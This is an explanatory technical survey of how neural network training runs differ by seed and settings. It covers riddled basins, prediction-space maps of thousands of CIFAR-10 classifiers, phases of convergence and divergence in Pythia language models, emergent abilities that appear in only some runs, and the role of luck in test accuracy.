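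### Riddled basins in a network with four weights

Chaos makes a path hard to predict, but nearby paths may still lead to the same destination. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) examines whether the destination can also be unpredictable. It studies basins of attraction, each of which is the set of all starting weights from which training leads to one destination. These are different from the low-loss basins in the barrier experiments. A basin of attraction is riddled if every starting point in it has other points arbitrarily close by that lead somewhere else.

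Their smallest model had one input, two hidden tanh units and four weights. They trained it on eight random examples with a learning rate of 2.7. If the two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. The weight settings where this happens form a plane that training cannot leave.

Within this plane the motion was chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.119. Networks near the plane approached it on average, since the largest exponent for movement away from it was −0.019. But over stretches of 32 steps, that exponent was positive 28.9% of the time, so some networks that came close moved away again. These either ended on another plane, where the two units are exact opposites, or had weights that grew without limit. Starting points with these different outcomes were mixed together at every magnification that Ly and Gong examined.

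To measure how far greater precision helps, they calculated the probability $f(\varepsilon)$ that two starting points at most $\varepsilon$ apart in each weight lead to different destinations. It followed

$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\phi}, \qquad \phi \approx 0.08.$$

If the boundary between the basins were smooth, $\phi$ would be 1, and halving the uncertainty in the starting weights would halve the chance of a different outcome. With $\phi = 0.08$, halving that chance requires starting weights about 5,800 times as precise.

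Ly and Gong looked for the same signs in real networks. They trained a 12-layer VGG network on MNIST, after cutting it down to 12,036 weights and mislabelling half of the training images. They defined a network's destination by which hidden units had shrunk to almost nothing after 30 epochs. The exponent was $0.000 \pm 0.002$ across ten orders of magnitude, and changing a weight by one bit led to a different destination about 48% of the time. The trained networks disagreed on about 2.9% of images, however small the initial difference.

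Mislabelled images were not essential, but the learning rate was important:

| Network and task | Learning rate | Disagreement between runs from nearly equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-12, MNIST with correct labels | 0.1 | 3.5% |
| VGG-12, MNIST with correct labels | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews | 0.00005 | 27% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews | 0.0000001 | 0.1% |

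Some of the 27% disagreement between the BERT networks may come from poor fine-tuning runs, because networks can disagree that often only if they average at least 13.5% error on those reviews. The four-weight model showed no riddling at a learning rate of 0.1.

An exponent near zero does not prove that a real network has riddled basins. If a gap doubles at every step, it grows from $10^{-10}$ to 1 in about 33 steps, while the VGG-12 runs lasted about 14,000. Ordinary sensitivity could thus erase every trace of the initial gap's size, at least down to the smallest difference a computer can store. Ly and Gong therefore present riddling only as a possible explanation for deep networks.

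Their destinations also don't correspond directly to low-loss basins. Two networks may lose different hidden units without having a barrier between them, and further training can change which units have vanished. Riddling could therefore be consistent with the ResNet-20 results, in which small perturbations late in training produced no barrier. Tiny changes might still decide which units vanish while leaving both copies in the same low-loss region.

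## Thousands of image classifiers compared by their predictions

Two networks that differ in a single weight before training can disagree on about a tenth of the test images afterwards. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how much networks differ when their architecture or optimiser changes. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, measured all these differences on one scale, using 2,296 training runs on CIFAR-10.

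The runs covered six architectures and three optimisers: SGD, SGD with Nesterov momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They also varied in batch size, weight decay and augmentation, and used ten seeds for the initial weights. Data order was not a separate factor, so differences between initialisations may partly reflect differences in data order. Each run saved about 70 checkpoints, with more early in training, for a total of 151,407 saved models.

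| Architecture | Weights | Median training error | Median test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 3.8 million | 1.5% | 39.7% |
| AllCNN (convolutional layers throughout) | 0.4 million | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| Small ResNet | 0.3 million | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| Large ResNet | 43.9 million | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| ConvMixer (convolutional, with large filters) | 0.6 million | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Vision transformer | 9.5 million | 0.3% | 32.7% |

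Mao and colleagues started 3,120 runs but left out those that failed to train, many of them vision transformers and large ResNets, so their results apply only to runs that trained successfully.

### Distances between lists of predictions

A network outputs ten probabilities for each of the 50,000 training images. The ten sum to one, so nine determine the tenth, and the network's full set of predictions can be represented as a point with 450,000 coordinates. The number of coordinates depends only on the number of images and classes, so the predictions of networks of any size or design are points in the same space.

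The distance between two such points is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the $N$ images:

$$d_B(P, Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)}.$$

For a single image with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the inner sum is $\sqrt{0.54} + \sqrt{0.04} \approx 0.935$, and the distance is $-\ln 0.935 \approx 0.067$. Identical predictions have a distance of zero. The distance from a network to the true labels is half its cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 \approx 1.15$ from the true labels. The smaller distances below can be compared with this value.

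Taking the logarithm image by image keeps large and small differences between networks distinguishable when there are many images. The Hellinger distance, a common alternative, multiplies the inner sums of all the images together and has a maximum of 2, so almost all pairs of networks would look equally far apart. With 1,000 images, two networks that differ by 0.067 per image have a Hellinger distance of 2.000, and two that differ by a tenth as much have one of 1.998.

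### Progress instead of epochs

Training runs can pass through the same functions at different speeds, so Mao and colleagues measured progress from uniform guessing to the true labels instead of counting epochs.

An image's class probabilities add up to one, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius one. The shortest route on that sphere from uniform guessing to the correct label is an arc. With two classes, the arc is 45° long. A prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 is 39.2° from the correct label, which is 13% of the way along the arc. With a probability of 0.9, it is 18.4° away, which is 59% of the way along.

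A whole network's progress $s$ is the fraction $\alpha$ of the route at which the average angle to its predictions is smallest:

$$s = \arg\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \arccos \sum_c \sqrt{p_n(c)\,p_n^{\alpha}(c)}.$$

Here $p_n^{\alpha}$ is the prediction for image $n$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along its arc. The distance between two runs is then their average Bhattacharyya distance at equal progress:

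$$d(u, v) = \int_0^1 d_B\big(P_{u(s)}, P_{v(s)}\big)\, ds.$$

Progress can differ from accuracy, since a network that is completely certain about every image has a progress of 1 even if it gets 68% of them wrong. Such extreme cases were rare on the training images, and progress closely tracked error ($R^2 = 0.95$ for training error and 0.88 for test error). But at low error, AllCNNs had unusually low progress and large ResNets unusually high progress, so networks of these two types with the same progress differ somewhat in accuracy.

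### A map of 151,407 models

To draw the models, Mao and colleagues used intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), a relative of multidimensional scaling. It centres the table of distances $D$ by subtracting the row and column averages, which gives

$$W = -\tfrac{1}{2} L D L, \qquad L_{uv} = \delta_{uv} - \tfrac{1}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $\delta_{uv}$ is 1 if $u = v$ and 0 otherwise. The eigenvectors of $W$ supply the coordinates, and the eigenvalues $\Lambda_k$ measure how much each one contributes. With all the coordinates, the map reproduces every distance exactly.

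Some eigenvalues are negative because no ordinary flat space can reproduce all these distances. Squared differences along the corresponding coordinates are subtracted from the distance instead of added. If two models differ by 0.5 along a positive coordinate and 0.4 along a negative one, their distance is $0.25 - 0.16 = 0.09$, although they look well separated on the page. The second coordinate of the CIFAR-10 training map has a negative eigenvalue, so some models appear more than 4 units from the true labels when their actual distance is below 0.2.

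How well the first few dimensions preserve the distances depends on the dataset:

| Predictions | Three dimensions | Fifty dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

The ImageNet figures come from 792 models saved across only 13 runs of three architectures. The CIFAR-10 result is more surprising, because three dimensions capture most of the structure in a 450,000-dimensional space.

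Mao and colleagues interpret the three dimensions by rebuilding the map from four points: uniform guessing, the true labels, and the average predictions of models early and late in their progress. After removing the models furthest from the main group, they found that this map preserved distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original. The dimensions therefore seem to describe a network's progress and which images it learns early or late. This fits the shared learning order that Hacohen and colleagues found. It also explains why the runs bend away from the shortest route, along which a network would learn every image at the same rate.

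About 1,500 saved models, from 370 runs, were far from the main group and had 90% error, the same as random guessing. Over half of these networks later reached zero training error.

Random walks cannot easily explain the shared map. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a single random walk looks low-dimensional, but independent walks head in different directions, so each one adds new dimensions. Mao and colleagues saw this in weight space, where the share of variance in the top few dimensions fell in proportion to the number of initialisations. In prediction space, however, runs from different initialisations shared the same few dimensions.

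### Architecture matters most, then the optimiser

Mao and colleagues grouped the runs that had reached zero training error by the distance between their trajectories. The groups corresponded mainly to architecture, with convolutional networks separate from fully connected networks and vision transformers. Architecture was also the most important predictor in a statistical model that used the training settings to predict these distances, followed by the optimiser and batch size.

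The effect of the optimiser depended on the architecture. Among convolutional networks, runs with Adam resembled each other more than they resembled runs with SGD. Fully connected networks and transformers showed no such split, and augmentation made more difference to them. Weight decay had little effect on the path, though networks trained with it generally ended with lower progress. The learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

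Small and large ResNets followed nearly the same path on the training images, but a large ResNet was further along it than a small one after the same number of steps. Switching to a different type of architecture changed the path.

The ranking does not include initialisation, because each distance was an average over the ten sets of initial weights. Mao and colleagues measured the effect of initialisation separately, using what they call tube width. For each combination of settings, they averaged the predictions of all runs at the same progress and measured how far each run was from that average.

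The median tube width was about 0.05 throughout training on the training images and rose slightly with progress on the test images. Towards the end of training, runs with augmentation spread out more than others on both training and test images. Different architectures had similar tube widths on the training images but differed more clearly on the test images.

A width of 0.05 is small compared with the distance of 1.15 between uniform guessing and the true labels, but less so compared with the effects of other settings. Cutting the grouping at a distance of 0.05 was enough to separate most combinations of settings. For small differences, the Bhattacharyya distance behaves like a squared distance, so two runs are typically about twice as far from each other as from their average. Two runs that differ only in initialisation can therefore be as far apart as the average paths of two similar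 training recipes. The experiment supports the claim that architecture matters more than initialisation, but it is less clear how initialisation compares with minor settings.

Language models show a similar contrast at the end of training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared models from the Pythia family. Separately trained models with 410 million weights differed from each other by about 0.11 bits per byte of text, and from larger models by 0.28 to 1.7 bits per byte. All these models had trained for the same number of steps, so part of the gap between sizes may come from some sizes being further along in training than others.

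### How runs can diverge inside a narrow tube

Benjamin and colleagues saw three runs follow the same path and then separate, while Mao and colleagues found that runs from different initialisations stayed close together throughout. The results are compatible, partly because the comparison by Mao and colleagues removes differences in speed. But they report that initialisation did not change the rate of progress, so speed probably explains more of the difference between architectures than between initialisations.

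The choice of images matters more. On training images, every successful run must end near the same point, the true labels. The inner sum in the Bhattacharyya formula is at least as large as its term for the correct class, so

$$d_B(P, Q) \le d_B(P, P_*) + d_B(Q, P_*),$$

where $P_*$ stands for the true labels. Apart from runs with more than 10% training error, all runs ended within about 0.02 of the true labels, so no two of them could finish more than about 0.04 apart. On test images, some runs ended as far as 0.58 from the true labels, which leaves room for a gap of up to 1.16. The slight widening of the tube on test images is therefore better evidence about late divergence than its steady width on training images.

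Two networks can also have a small average distance between them and still label many images differently. Suppose one predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9) on 10.7% of images, and their predictions are identical on the rest. Their distance is 0.51 on each image where they disagree, so their average distance is only 0.055. That is well within the range of the measured tube widths, yet 10.7% is the rate of disagreement Summers and Dinneen found between fully trained CIFAR-10 networks.

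Nor does a good map in three dimensions rule out differences between individual runs. The percentages in the table of dimensions measure explained stress, which for the first $d$ dimensions is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d} \Lambda_k^2}{\sum_k \Lambda_k^2}}.$$

Squaring the eigenvalues gives little weight to differences spread over many dimensions. Suppose one shared direction has an eigenvalue of 100, and 99 run-specific directions each have an eigenvalue of 1. The shared direction then has an explained stress of 90%, although it accounts for only half the total variance.

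*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives an example of differences between models that do not fit in a few dimensions. Its 50 transformers, trained on a number theory problem, agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average. Every pair disagreed by almost the same amount, and a three-dimensional map represented these differences poorly because at most four points can all be equally far apart in three dimensions.

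Networks with similar overall performance can also disagree on individual examples. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks with different training histories after 10,000 further steps of common training. Their accuracies averaged 98.6% and 98.5%, and they disagreed on 2.74% of predictions. If accuracy and disagreement were measured on the same test images, the networks could have disagreed on at most 2.9% of them, the sum of their error rates, so they shared very few errors.

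### Runs that start somewhere else

Most of the networks started near uniform guessing, which helps to explain why their early paths were similar. To test other starting points, Mao and colleagues trained AllCNNs to fit random labels on the CIFAR-10 images, then continued training with the correct labels. They used three sets of random labels and ten initialisations.

The networks moved towards uniform guessing but did not go all the way back to it and start again. The shortest route from the random labels to the correct ones stays at least 0.83 from uniform guessing, whereas the networks came within 0.1 to 0.5 of it. At a progress of about 0.27, which they usually reached within three epochs, most were less than 0.15 from networks that had trained normally. This is a loose definition of rejoining the path, since 0.15 is three times the tube width and about the usual distance between runs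 with different settings.

On test images, these networks also came close to the normal ones midway through training, but then moved away again and finished with higher test error. Networks can therefore follow nearly the same path on the training images and still generalise differently. The experiment used only one architecture and one set of training settings, so it does not show how general this result is.

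On ImageNet, an untrained ResNet-50's predictions were almost as far from uniform guessing as the true labels are, though this was not intended. It happened because batch normalisation relies on running averages, which the software had not yet estimated. The averages settled after 5 to 10 training steps. Whether random networks "start at the same function" can therefore depend on how the software evaluates them before the first step.

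### Why a few dimensions are enough

Networks that fitted random labels also followed low-dimensional paths, so the low dimension does not depend on the labels having a pattern to learn. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) later traced it to the images and the starting point, and found that linear classifiers cover a similar region of prediction space. A map built only from linear models preserved the distances among all the models, linear and deep, nearly as well as a map built from all of them, but it was less accurate for distances among the deep networks alone.

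Linear models are simple enough to analyse exactly because their kernel stays fixed during training. In these models, the number of dimensions the runs occupy depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decrease, how large the target weights are compared with the initial ones, and how many steps training lasts. The targets, which are the same in every run, account for the few largest dimensions, and the random initial weights for the many small ones.

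If the initial weights have variance $\sigma_w^2$ and the learning rate is $\alpha$, the spread that the weights add in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, summed over $T$ steps, is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{1 - (1 - \alpha\lambda)^{2T}}{2 - \alpha\lambda}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.5, a weak direction ($\lambda = 0.001$) has added less than 1% as much spread as a strong one ($\lambda = 1$) after 10 steps, but 47% as much after 1,000 steps. With longer training, initialisation therefore accounts for a larger share of the map, and representing the runs takes more dimensions.

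This does not explain late divergence, because runs with the same fixed kernel never move apart on the training examples. Their initial differences in weak directions fade slowly, so they still contribute to the total difference.

The theory also predicts more dimensions when the initial weights are large. According to the 2025 paper, the earlier experiments support this because networks started far from the usual initialisation did not stay in a few dimensions. But in the 2023 paper, three dimensions explained more than 87% of the structure for the AllCNNs that had first learned random labels. It is therefore still unclear how unusual starting points affect deep networks.

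An extension of the theory gives different models different kernels, as different architectures would have, which brings it closer to real networks. The runs can then spread over more dimensions, but still relatively few if the eigenvalues of every kernel decrease quickly. Each kernel remains fixed, however, while the kernels that Fort and colleagues measured in real networks changed during training.

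## Language models trained from several random seeds

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which train on the same pictures dozens or hundreds of times. A language model in pre-training sees most of its text only once, and it predicts the next word-piece instead of one label per input. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their seeds. As training went on, the models became more alike, then less alike, and then, if large enough, slowly more alike again.

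### Ten runs at each of five sizes

The models came from PolyPythias (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a suite built for studying differences between runs. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and used the Pile, a collection of English text. Each step covered 1,024 sequences of 2,048 word-pieces, or about 300 billion word-pieces over a full run.

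Each run's seed determined its initial weights and data order. It also changed the training sequences, because the program shuffled whole documents before joining them and cutting the result into sequences. The suite therefore shows how much runs differ overall, but not how much of the difference comes from the initial weights and how much from the data order.

Two of the largest runs, with seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes and finished with unusually low scores. To find out when these runs went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread, and sorted the checkpoints into five states. The two runs departed from the usual sequence of states long before their scores dropped. However, predicting a run's final score from its states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

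### Closer, further apart, then closer again

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) at each model size and ran the models on 4,662 word-pieces of held-out text. For each pair of runs of the same size, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities the two runs gave to every possible next word-piece. They then averaged it over all the contexts (the text before each word-piece) and all the pairs at that size.

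| Phase | Steps | Share of training completed by the end | What the models output | Distance between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0–16 | 0.01% | Nearly the same probability for every word-piece | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | 0.2% | Word frequencies, whatever the context | Falls quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | 1.4% | Predictions that start to use the context | Rises quickly |
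| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | 100% | Predictions that use the context and gradually settle | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

The phases look similar in length on a plot with a logarithmic time axis, but the first three take up only 1.4% of training.

The runs differ at the start because random initial weights make each model's output slightly uneven. If the logits of two models carry independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence between the models is about $\sigma^2$ nats, so a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.25 nats. All runs then learn the same word frequencies, which replace this noise and make the runs more alike than they were before training. By the end of training, the smallest models are about as far apart as they were at the start.

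The loss on the held-out text fell throughout, even while the runs were moving apart. An invented example shows how runs can move apart while approaching the same target. Suppose there are two equally common contexts and two possible next words. The first word has a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in the other. Two runs both learn the word frequencies first, then learn the contexts one at a time, in opposite orders.

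| What each run has learned | Loss of each run (nats) | Divergence between the runs (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequencies only | 0.69 | 0 |
| One context, a different one in each run | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Both contexts | 0.33 | 0 |

Both runs improve at every stage, but they disagree while each knows something that the other does not.

### Word frequencies come before context

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, had already studied the stage at which the runs are most alike. They tested Pythia models trained on ordinary text on two kinds of random text. They generated the first by drawing each word-piece independently according to its frequency in the Pile (its unigram probability), and the second by drawing each word-piece according to how often it follows the previous one (its bigram probability).

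Loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the unigram text. At that point, the models' predictions roughly matched the simple frequencies. Loss then rose until about step 1,024, as the models began to predict patterns that the random text lacked. It later fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the kind of text from the earlier part of a sequence. Late checkpoints of the largest model, which has 12 billion weights, predicted word-pieces better towards the end of a random sequence than near its start, which supports this explanation.

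The frequencies of single word-pieces and of adjacent pairs are the text equivalent of the averages and covariances that image classifiers learn first. If each word-piece is represented as a list of zeros with a single one in the position for that word-piece, the average of these lists gives the frequency of each word-piece. The average product of entry $i$ at one position in the text and entry $j$ at the next gives the frequency of word-piece $i$ followed by word-piece $j$. Belrose and colleagues proved the same correspondence for sequences of any length.

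The seed had very little effect on these curves. That fits the close agreement between runs at this stage, though the test compared each run with the simple frequencies rather than with the other runs.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order in a wider range of models. They trained a transformer like Pythia and two architectures without attention, Mamba and RWKV, from six seeds each. Runs with the same seed used the same text at the same steps. They also analysed existing Pythia and GPT-2 models, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints. In every model, predictions first came to resemble single-word frequencies, then the frequencies of pairs, triples and longer sequences. When single-word frequencies mattered most, a simple formula based on word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity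 in meaning to the context explained 86–98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities for words.

From step 80 to the end of training at step 4,000, the log-probabilities from their 18 newly trained models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures. This seems to conflict with the sharp divergence, but correlation ignores differences in how confident two models are. Suppose one model gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of these numbers, rescaled to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The correlation between their log-probabilities is exactly 1, yet the divergence from the first to the second is 0.19 nats. Much of the correlation may also come from the difference between common and rare words, which every model learns early.

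### Frequent words converge and rare words do not

The average distance hides large differences between word-pieces. During the sharp divergence, the runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared stayed fairly close on frequent word-pieces but moved far apart on rare ones. On the rare ones, they ended training further apart than they started.

Function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, followed a similar pattern to frequent word-pieces. Runs ended much closer on them than on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the largest models, agreement on nouns was no better at the end than at the start, and on some kinds of noun it was worse. Agreement was somewhat better on verbs, except for participles.

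Function words are also common, so the effects of part of speech and frequency are hard to separate. Fehlauer and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that included both. Frequency had almost no effect until about step 256. After that, the models agreed more closely on more frequent words, even after controlling for part of speech.

Runs agreed closely on word-pieces that the finished model predicted with near certainty, such as the end of a word whose beginning was already visible. They agreed less on word-pieces with more than one bit of surprisal, but agreement varied little between one bit and eight.

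In the first two phases, the distance between runs was about the same in every context. It began to vary widely across contexts only when the runs diverged. This is further evidence that the models hardly used context before then.

### How firm is the pattern?

The early phases coincide with learning-rate warm-up, which lasts for roughly the first 1,400 steps. If the learning rate rises linearly over that period, it reaches 1% of its peak by step 16 and 18% by step 256. The first 16 steps then add up to about a tenth of one step at the peak learning rate, so the uniform phase may reflect only how small these updates are. The exact step at which each phase begins therefore depends on the training recipe.

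The order of the phases is harder to attribute to warm-up. Belrose and colleagues trained two of the smaller models with a warm-up about ten times as long, which did not consistently change the shape of their curves. The three smallest models in Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison shared one learning-rate schedule but converged to different degrees. Neither result rules out an effect of the learning rate on the distance between runs. The learning rate declines slowly after warm-up, and smaller steps could bring runs closer by reducing the random movement in each. Nobody has tested how much of the reconvergence this explains.

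The sample is also limited to English text and five seeds, which give only ten pairs of runs at each size. The five include seed 3, one of the two seeds with loss spikes at 410 million weights, so it affects four of the ten pairs at that size. Leaving it out might make the reconvergence there look stronger.

The distance between runs went through broadly the same phases on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Runs of MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides, also diverged and then slowly reconverged. MultiBERT has no checkpoints between initialisation and step 20,000, so the first two phases could not be checked.

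### Induction heads form at about the same time

Reconvergence starts around the time the models become better at using distant context. Fehlauer and colleagues connect this with induction heads, which they suggest may also make training more stable. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier word-pieces to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word-piece and raises the probability of whatever came next, so after "Ada Lovelace … Ada" it raises the probability of "Lovelace".

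So far the link is only a coincidence in time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give reasons to doubt that it is a simple one. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, they could predict the step $U$ at which induction heads begin to form from the batch size $B$ and the sequence length $C$:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

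Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads appeared, but reconvergence depends strongly on size, so the appearance of induction heads cannot by itself explain reconvergence. According to the formula, the heads should appear after about 390 steps with Pythia's batch size and sequence length. This is early in the sharp divergence and well before reconvergence starts, although the heads take time to strengthen after they first appear.

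Aoyama and colleagues prevented induction heads from forming by using very short sequences or text with few repeated word pairs. Training several runs this way could settle whether reconvergence requires induction heads. If the runs still reconverged, the heads would not be necessary.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Averages over ordinary text can also hide abilities that only some runs have. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 runs at each model size, with different initial weights and data orders. At many sizes the scores had two peaks, one for runs that could add the longer numbers and one for runs that could not.

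This can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose successful runs score 90% and the rest score zero. If the chance of success rises from 40% to 60% at the next model size, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. A researcher who trains one model per size may well see only the jump. In the addition experiment, the chance of success mostly rose gradually with size. However, successful runs first appeared abruptly, when the models had three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads per layer.

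A strict pass mark can create an artificial gap between success and failure, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the loss, which varies continuously, and still found the two peaks.

They found the same split in two tasks involving language:

- They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pre-trained model with half a billion weights, and trained 80 such copies further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, some still scored near zero while others reached at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around that level or better. The split was therefore mostly about whether a copy had learned to give an answer in the right format.
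- They trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different rules. One rule follows the grammatical structure of the sentence and the other only the order of its words. On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, most six-layer models always followed the grammar, but some always followed the word order. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, without following either rule consistently.

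The distribution of training loss across runs had only one peak, so runs can look alike on the training objective and still behave completely differently on a particular kind of new input.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at when such abilities appear within a run. They gave prompts to all ten Pythia runs at each size and found the first checkpoint at which the correct next word-piece was the most likely. One prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, so the answer was 9. Others tested whether a model could continue a numbered list or work out which of two people in a sentence had received something. An ability could appear at very different steps in different runs, and in some small models it never appeared. Larger models acquired these abilities earlier on average, and all ten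 runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the counting task. They attribute these differences to the initial weights, but the seeds also changed the data order.

The probability of the correct answer usually jumped between one checkpoint and the next. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. An attention head computes

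$$\text{output} = S\,V,$$

where $S$ records how much each word-piece draws on each earlier one and $V$ holds the information it can draw. They replaced $S$ in up to 16 heads and left everything else in the earlier model unchanged. This restored most of the missing performance. The earlier model could already use the right information, but did not yet look for it in the right place.

This is stronger evidence than two changes happening at the same time, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the ability appeared. The evidence is still limited, because they chose the 16 heads that raised the correct answer most on the same prompt, and a pattern that points straight at the answer supplies much of the solution. The most important heads also overlapped only partly between prompts for the same task. All of the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were simple.

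A second intervention, by Baherwani and colleagues, took place while a one-layer transformer was training on strings of 16 random bits. Each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the output, so a partly correct attention pattern gives little guidance towards the full one. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model found another set of three bits. Models trained from different seeds found the sets in different orders. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct positions, the flat periods disappeared and the model learned almost at once. For this task, at least, the difficulty of finding the right attention pattern caused the delay.

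### What reconvergence does to the simple picture

Abilities that appear at random times could produce both divergence and reconvergence. If a fraction $F$ of runs has acquired an ability, the chance that exactly one of two independent runs has it is

$$2F(1-F).$$

The chance that exactly one of two runs has learned an ability is zero before any run has learned it, peaks at 0.5 when half of them have, and returns to zero once they all have. If only 60% of runs ever learn it, as might happen in a small model, the chance stays at 0.48. This pattern would explain why larger models reconverge and the smallest do not. It is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how much of the distance between runs comes from abilities of this kind.

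Language models trained from different seeds first become more similar, so their early agreement is partly learned. They then diverge, and the main divergence is over after 1.4% of training. After that, the larger models gradually become more similar again. The simple account, in which runs agree early and diverge late, therefore needs changing for language models, although it still holds for rare words.

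Language models may differ from classifiers in this way partly because classifiers are trained repeatedly on the same examples. The three small networks of Benjamin and colleagues could fit their 5,000 training images perfectly and still disagree about new ones. A language model that keeps receiving new text can lower its loss only by predicting that text better, which pushes every run towards the same probabilities.

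Whether runs reconverge also depends on the measure, since their probabilities can evidently move closer without the runs agreeing on more answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs' answers to multiple-choice science questions and found that agreement, corrected for chance, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the peak arose because all the runs first settled on the same wrong answers.

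The runs also do not appear to be heading for complete agreement. Kishino and colleagues excluded the two runs with loss spikes and found that finished models with 410 million weights differed by about as much as a single run changes over 1,000 steps shortly after warm-up. By the end, each run's outputs were changing very little. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance this model's weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared distance its outputs had moved grew only as the number of steps to the power 0.15. At those rates, ten times as many steps would multiply the squared distance by more than 10 for the weights but by only 1.4 for the outputs.

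It is unknown whether reconvergence goes further in larger models. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights from different seeds in 2024, but did not release their checkpoints. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most language models are released without alternative seeds or pre-training checkpoints. The trend from 14 million to 410 million weights suggests closer agreement in larger models, but current leading models are far larger than these.

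## How finished networks differ from one seed to the next

Training runs can learn different functions and still perform equally well. Suppose two networks sort ten photographs into cats and dogs. Both get six easy photographs right. The other four are ambiguous, and any run has an even chance of getting each of them right. The two networks can then both get eight right while making mistakes on different photographs.

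| Ambiguous photograph | Correct label | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cat | Cat | Dog |
| 2 | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| 3 | Dog | Dog | Cat |
| 4 | Dog | Cat | Dog |

Both networks are 80% accurate, but they disagree on 40% of the photographs. One run in 16 would get all four ambiguous photographs right and score 100%. On new photographs of the same kind, that run would average 80%, because its higher score was due to chance.

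### How much of the spread is luck

In a study first titled *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan measured how much of the difference between real runs comes from this kind of luck. The main experiment trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs of each length. The seeds changed the initial weights, data order and augmentation. After 64 epochs, the average test accuracy was 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

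To see whether the lucky runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best single run was no better than average there.

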